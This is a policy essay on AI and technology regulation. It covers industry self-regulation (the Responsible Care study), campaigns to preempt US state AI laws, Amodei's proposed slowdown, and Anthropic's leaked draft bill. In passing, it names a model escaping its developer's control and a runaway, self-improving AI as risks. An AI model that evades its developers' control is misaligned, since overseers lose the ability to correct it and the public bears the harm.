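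Hidden exposure makes the problem worse, because officials who wait for trouble before acting must be able to see it. In September 2008, regulators were still learning how much AIG owed. FTX's customers could see a balance on a screen but had no way to check whether the coins existed. In both cases the full danger became clear only when people demanded their money or collateral, and by then it was too late for a new rule to protect them.

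The industry may also have become strong enough to resist regulation. Born cites the Commission's count that financial companies spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, and that their employees and political committees gave more than $1 billion to campaigns. Hennessey and colleagues object that lobbying in Washington cannot explain bank failures in Germany or Iceland. That is a fair objection to blaming the crisis on lobbying, but lobbying can still make a late law harder to pass. Companies also fought the new rules after Dodd-Frank passed. In 2012 two industry associations persuaded a court to throw out limits on the size of traders' positions, and the CFTC did not adopt a replacement until 2020.

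Without these conditions, waiting can do little harm. In 2010 a bitcoin cost less than a dollar and hardly anyone owned one, so a custody law would have protected very few people. The lack of such a law by early 2014 is harder to excuse. The duty to keep a customer's property separate from one's own is far older than bitcoin, and legislators did not need to understand the technology to apply it.

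The American officials who chose to wait in 1999 could not have known which derivatives would cause trouble. This uncertainty, the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, was a reasonable objection to detailed rules on how to design a swap, but a much weaker one to making dealers report their contracts to a regulator. Reporting would have cost dealers some money, but it would have let officials see by 2006 how much mortgage protection a single insurance company had sold.

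## When the argument has served to avoid accountability

The officials who opposed Brooksley Born's inquiry into derivatives said it would put existing contracts in doubt, and many of them probably believed it. Evidence of motive rarely becomes public, and a person can sincerely believe an argument and also profit from it. Defining avoidance by conduct is therefore more practical than defining it by motive. A company or official uses the speed of technology to avoid accountability if they cite it to oppose a binding rule while favoring an arrangement that lets nobody outside the industry check for harm or penalize it.

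### Four signs of avoidance

Four kinds of conduct suggest that someone is using the argument this way, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests avoidance | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker also opposes binding rules that officials can revise | Such rules answer the worry about outdated law | The speaker may distrust the agency or expect it to be slow |
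| The voluntary scheme has no outside monitoring or penalties | Nobody can tell whether it protects people | The scheme may be new, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another |
| The scheme fades when the threat of law passes | Members may have joined only to prevent the law | The danger may have shrunk, or the members may have gone out of business |
| The speaker seeks binding protection for itself, such as immunity from lawsuits or a bar on other governments' rules | The speaker trusts legislators to write lasting rules when those rules help | The protection may also benefit the public |

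Opposition to revisable rules is probably the most informative sign that the argument is being used to avoid accountability. Someone who believes that agencies have become too rigid might reject delegated rulemaking in good faith, but it is harder to explain why they would also reject expiry dates and scheduled reviews.

A code that weakens over time is harder to interpret. NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA because the feared accidents had not happened, and a good code should allow for that. The online privacy codes declined after 2001 as the threat of a law receded, but the dot-com crash hit their members at about the same time.

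The signs also overlap. A company that dislikes every kind of rule will show several of them for that one reason, so three signs are not three independent pieces of evidence. And a company may show none of them because it has learned to accept a weak rule.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

A code without penalties might still work, because members could shame the worst performers, teach one another better methods or come to care more about safety. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested this on Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

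The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own goals and assessed its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

Nash observes that trade associations write codes like this in industries that citizens and officials distrust or think unsafe. Comparing an industry that has a code with one that doesn't would therefore be misleading. King and Lenox instead compared members with non-members within the chemical industry, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities that federal law required to report their releases of toxic chemicals.

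1. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated the releases to expect from a facility of a given size *s*, using the formula *a* + *bs* + *cs*².
3. They subtracted the expected releases from the actual ones. A positive result meant that a facility was dirtier than similar facilities.
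4. They averaged these scores for each company and measured how quickly members and non-members improved.

Companies with worse records than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it.

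The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. Without the comparison, the trade association could easily have credited its code with the drop. The code may have had some indirect effect. Non-members improved faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to them. But the study was possible only because a binding rule made companies report their releases.

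### When self-regulation works better

Part of the explanation may be that pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's reputation, which the company can also repair with advertising. Lobster fishermen, by contrast, lose income if the lobsters run out. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes a group in Port Lincoln, Australia, who limited their own catches and ended up earning more for less work. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. AI companies are closer to the chemical companies than to the fishermen, because much of the harm from a runaway model would fall on other people.

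King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that an earlier study had found highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Few companies were involved, and they hardly competed. The institute could also pass its findings to the federal nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely and have no comparable regulator.

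Andrew King, who co-wrote the study, writes in the Tuck article that the chemical industry later added outside checks to its code and a way to discipline members, and that newer research "seems to suggest" these changes helped. King has an interest in this account because it credits the study with prompting the reforms. Still, an ineffective code can improve, and the early lack of outside checks does not prove that members never meant to comply.

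But outside checks may not be enough. In *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, Coglianese reviews three other voluntary programs: ISO 14001, a standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment; labels for wood from sustainably managed forests; and LEED, a rating system for energy-efficient buildings. Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021) quotes his conclusion that soft law can be "quite limited in what it actually achieves." Coglianese grants that such programs are easier to set up when politicians are deadlocked, and easier to adapt later. All three use outside certifiers, so a lack of monitoring can't fully explain their limits. Because the programs are voluntary, a landowner who wants to clear a forest can decline to apply for the label.

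### The campaign against state AI laws

State legislatures have passed most of the binding US rules written specifically for AI. Since 2025, some politicians and companies have tried to stop the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer had proposed a similar pause a year earlier to allow time to learn about the technology.

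In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, partly because the ban threatened laws that protected children and musicians. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. House leaders tried to attach a new version to that year's defense bill but gave up in early December.

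President Trump then acted without Congress. The table shows the main federal proposals, with details from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws.

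| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rule in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the House budget bill | No enforcement of most of them for ten years | None |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | The Justice Department challenges them in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money | None |
| June 2026 | Draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
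| July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Existing consumer protection law |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan | No new state duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Federal rules on frontier AI |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can pressure a state. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits were only one cause, since the governor had asked for changes from the beginning and legislators had already delayed the 2024 law.

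The industry also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

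Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democratic leaders want an AI law, though the White House may resist. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard. On November 19 Trahan called for her bill to become a "floor," so that more protective state laws would survive. In a year and a half, the main proposal in Congress had changed from overriding state laws without replacing them to setting a national minimum.

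### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption have a reasonable complaint about fifty different sets of rules. If complying with each state's AI laws cost a company $20,000 a year in legal work, complying with all fifty would cost $1 million. That would be 20 percent of revenue for a startup with sales of $5 million, but 0.02 percent for a company with sales of $5 billion. Differing laws can therefore protect large companies from smaller competitors, even if nobody intended them to.

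Large states can also decide for everyone else, even though people in Texas have no vote in California. State legislatures have fewer technical staff than Congress, and some AI risks, such as foreign espionage, are plainly a federal responsibility. Supporters also fear that conflicting laws would slow American companies competing with China.

The burden is probably smaller than one would expect from the number of states. Many state AI laws cover narrow subjects such as political deepfakes. The main duties in the California and New York laws on frontier AI apply only to large companies. Every state has its own law on when companies must tell people about a data breach, and Congress has never replaced these laws with a general one. Companies complain about the differences but have adapted to them.

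These are good reasons for a federal law, but weaker reasons for blocking state laws before one exists. A company that wanted only uniform rules could have asked Congress to write the national rule first.

### What the signs suggest

The 2025 moratorium shows three of the four signs. It made no exception for state laws that an agency could update or that expired on a fixed date. Apart from general law, it would have left companies' own pledges, which had no outside enforcement, as the main protection against catastrophic risks from AI. The moratorium would itself have been binding, and it would have protected companies from other governments' rules.

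A ten-year ban on state AI laws also fits badly with the claim that AI changes too fast for legislators, because Congress would have had to guess whether states would need such laws in 2035. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this objection in The New York Times in June 2025. Supporters of the ban could point out that a later Congress could lift it, but a later Congress could also repeal a safety rule, and people who argue that AI moves too fast for rules seldom accept that answer.

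It is too early to tell whether the companies will keep their promises. The threat of law has grown since the attack on Hugging Face, and the companies have promised more, including the outside audits in the White House accord. If Congress blocked state laws without setting strict rules of its own, it would become clearer whether those audits depended on the threat of law.

The moratorium would have left in place general laws that treated AI like other technologies, so someone harmed by a model could still have sued for negligence or fraud. A supporter who agrees with Dickinson that courts should handle harm under general law could have backed the moratorium consistently. The signs also fit the FRONTIER Act much less well, since that bill would put binding rules on developers.

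### The "law lag" story

Critics object more broadly that the picture of law chasing technology hides the people who decide how fast a technology moves. In The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment*, the social scientists Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm attack this picture, which their colleague Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative." They argue that governments have promoted AI for years through research money, tax breaks and national strategies. In May 2023, for example, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Lawmakers who then say that AI took them by surprise helped to build it.

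Doezema and Frahm argue that governments chose to rely on soft law and let companies help write it. At least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. The EU's original proposal for its AI Act left out general-purpose models, and many commentators said that ChatGPT had overtaken the law. But Doezema and Frahm cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had lobbied to keep these models out. If so, the omission, which is the best recent example of technology overtaking a rule, was partly a political choice.

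Doezema and Frahm go too far in calling ChatGPT the "offspring" of government policy. Microsoft reportedly committed about $10 billion to OpenAI in the same year as the $140 million grant program, and public money explains little about when the product appeared. The claim that law lags behind technology also doesn't always serve companies that want to avoid regulation. Doezema and Frahm's examples include a 2023 open letter whose signatories used it to demand a six-month pause in AI development.

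In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for faster lawmaking by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, which is close to Doezema and Frahm's point. Amodei's two claims are compatible, since legislators can be slow and still share responsibility for how fast companies move.

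### Companies that ask for regulation

Public choice theory, which assumes that officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests in politics, predicts that companies often gain from having more rules. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A large company has a lot to gain from a favorable rule and can pay people to lobby for it, while the cost is spread across millions of customers who each lose too little to organize. The company may also be able to afford to comply with a rule that would ruin a smaller rival.

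On this view, an AI company that asks for law may be avoiding competition, much as a company that opposes law may be avoiding accountability. The theory cannot show that a particular rule is bad, because a rule that protects the public may also help a large company. One way to test the theory is to check who would pay for the rule and whom it would keep out of the market.

### Amodei's call to slow down

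In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Amodei cited recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thought even an extra year or two would help. Under the plan, developers would host outside evaluators, coordinate on safety and agree on common standards across democratic countries, with international agreements to follow.

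Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. That fits the public choice theory, but the reaction of Anthropic's rivals fits it less well. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, although a slowdown could have kept them in second place or lower.

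They might still have gained as a group, because newer companies would find it harder to catch up with them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluations but warned that a "handful of entities" must not control AI. A Chinese government spokesperson called the American companies' warnings "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. A slowdown that left out Chinese developers could lose the American leaders much of their advantage, so it would be an odd plan for a company interested only in keeping its position.

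Anthropic said it would host outside evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. But White also reports that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. A company can have good reasons to prefer one evaluator to another, but the decision shows why letting companies choose their evaluators is a poor substitute for testing required by law.

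### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms.

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
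- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- The law would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

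The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted expensive rules to keep out rivals. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that they would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Cheap, undemanding audits would do little to keep out new companies. The draft fits Stigler's broader claim better, since a company under pressure to accept regulation had proposed a mild version of it.

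It also included a protection that suggests avoidance of accountability. The Commerce Department could no longer have forced Anthropic to withdraw models by letter, as it did in June. Anthropic's complaint about that letter was fair, but a court hearing can protect a company from arbitrary orders without requiring proof that a disaster is imminent. Amodei's own case for slowing down was that developers do not understand their models well enough to be confident in them. If so, a government could rarely prove that a disaster is imminent.

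In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the text put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that the omissions matter because people who circulate a bill show what they would accept.

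Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause. On December 7 Amodei said that the clause had been too broad and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also admitted that he had not read the text. His account may be true, but a company that asks for strict law is responsible for the bill it hands to legislators.

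Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states. According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he also promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, and a power to delay or block dangerous models. Several of these would cost Anthropic money and delay its work. The new Congress will be able to see whether the company lobbies for them when a bill such as the FRONTIER Act comes to a vote.
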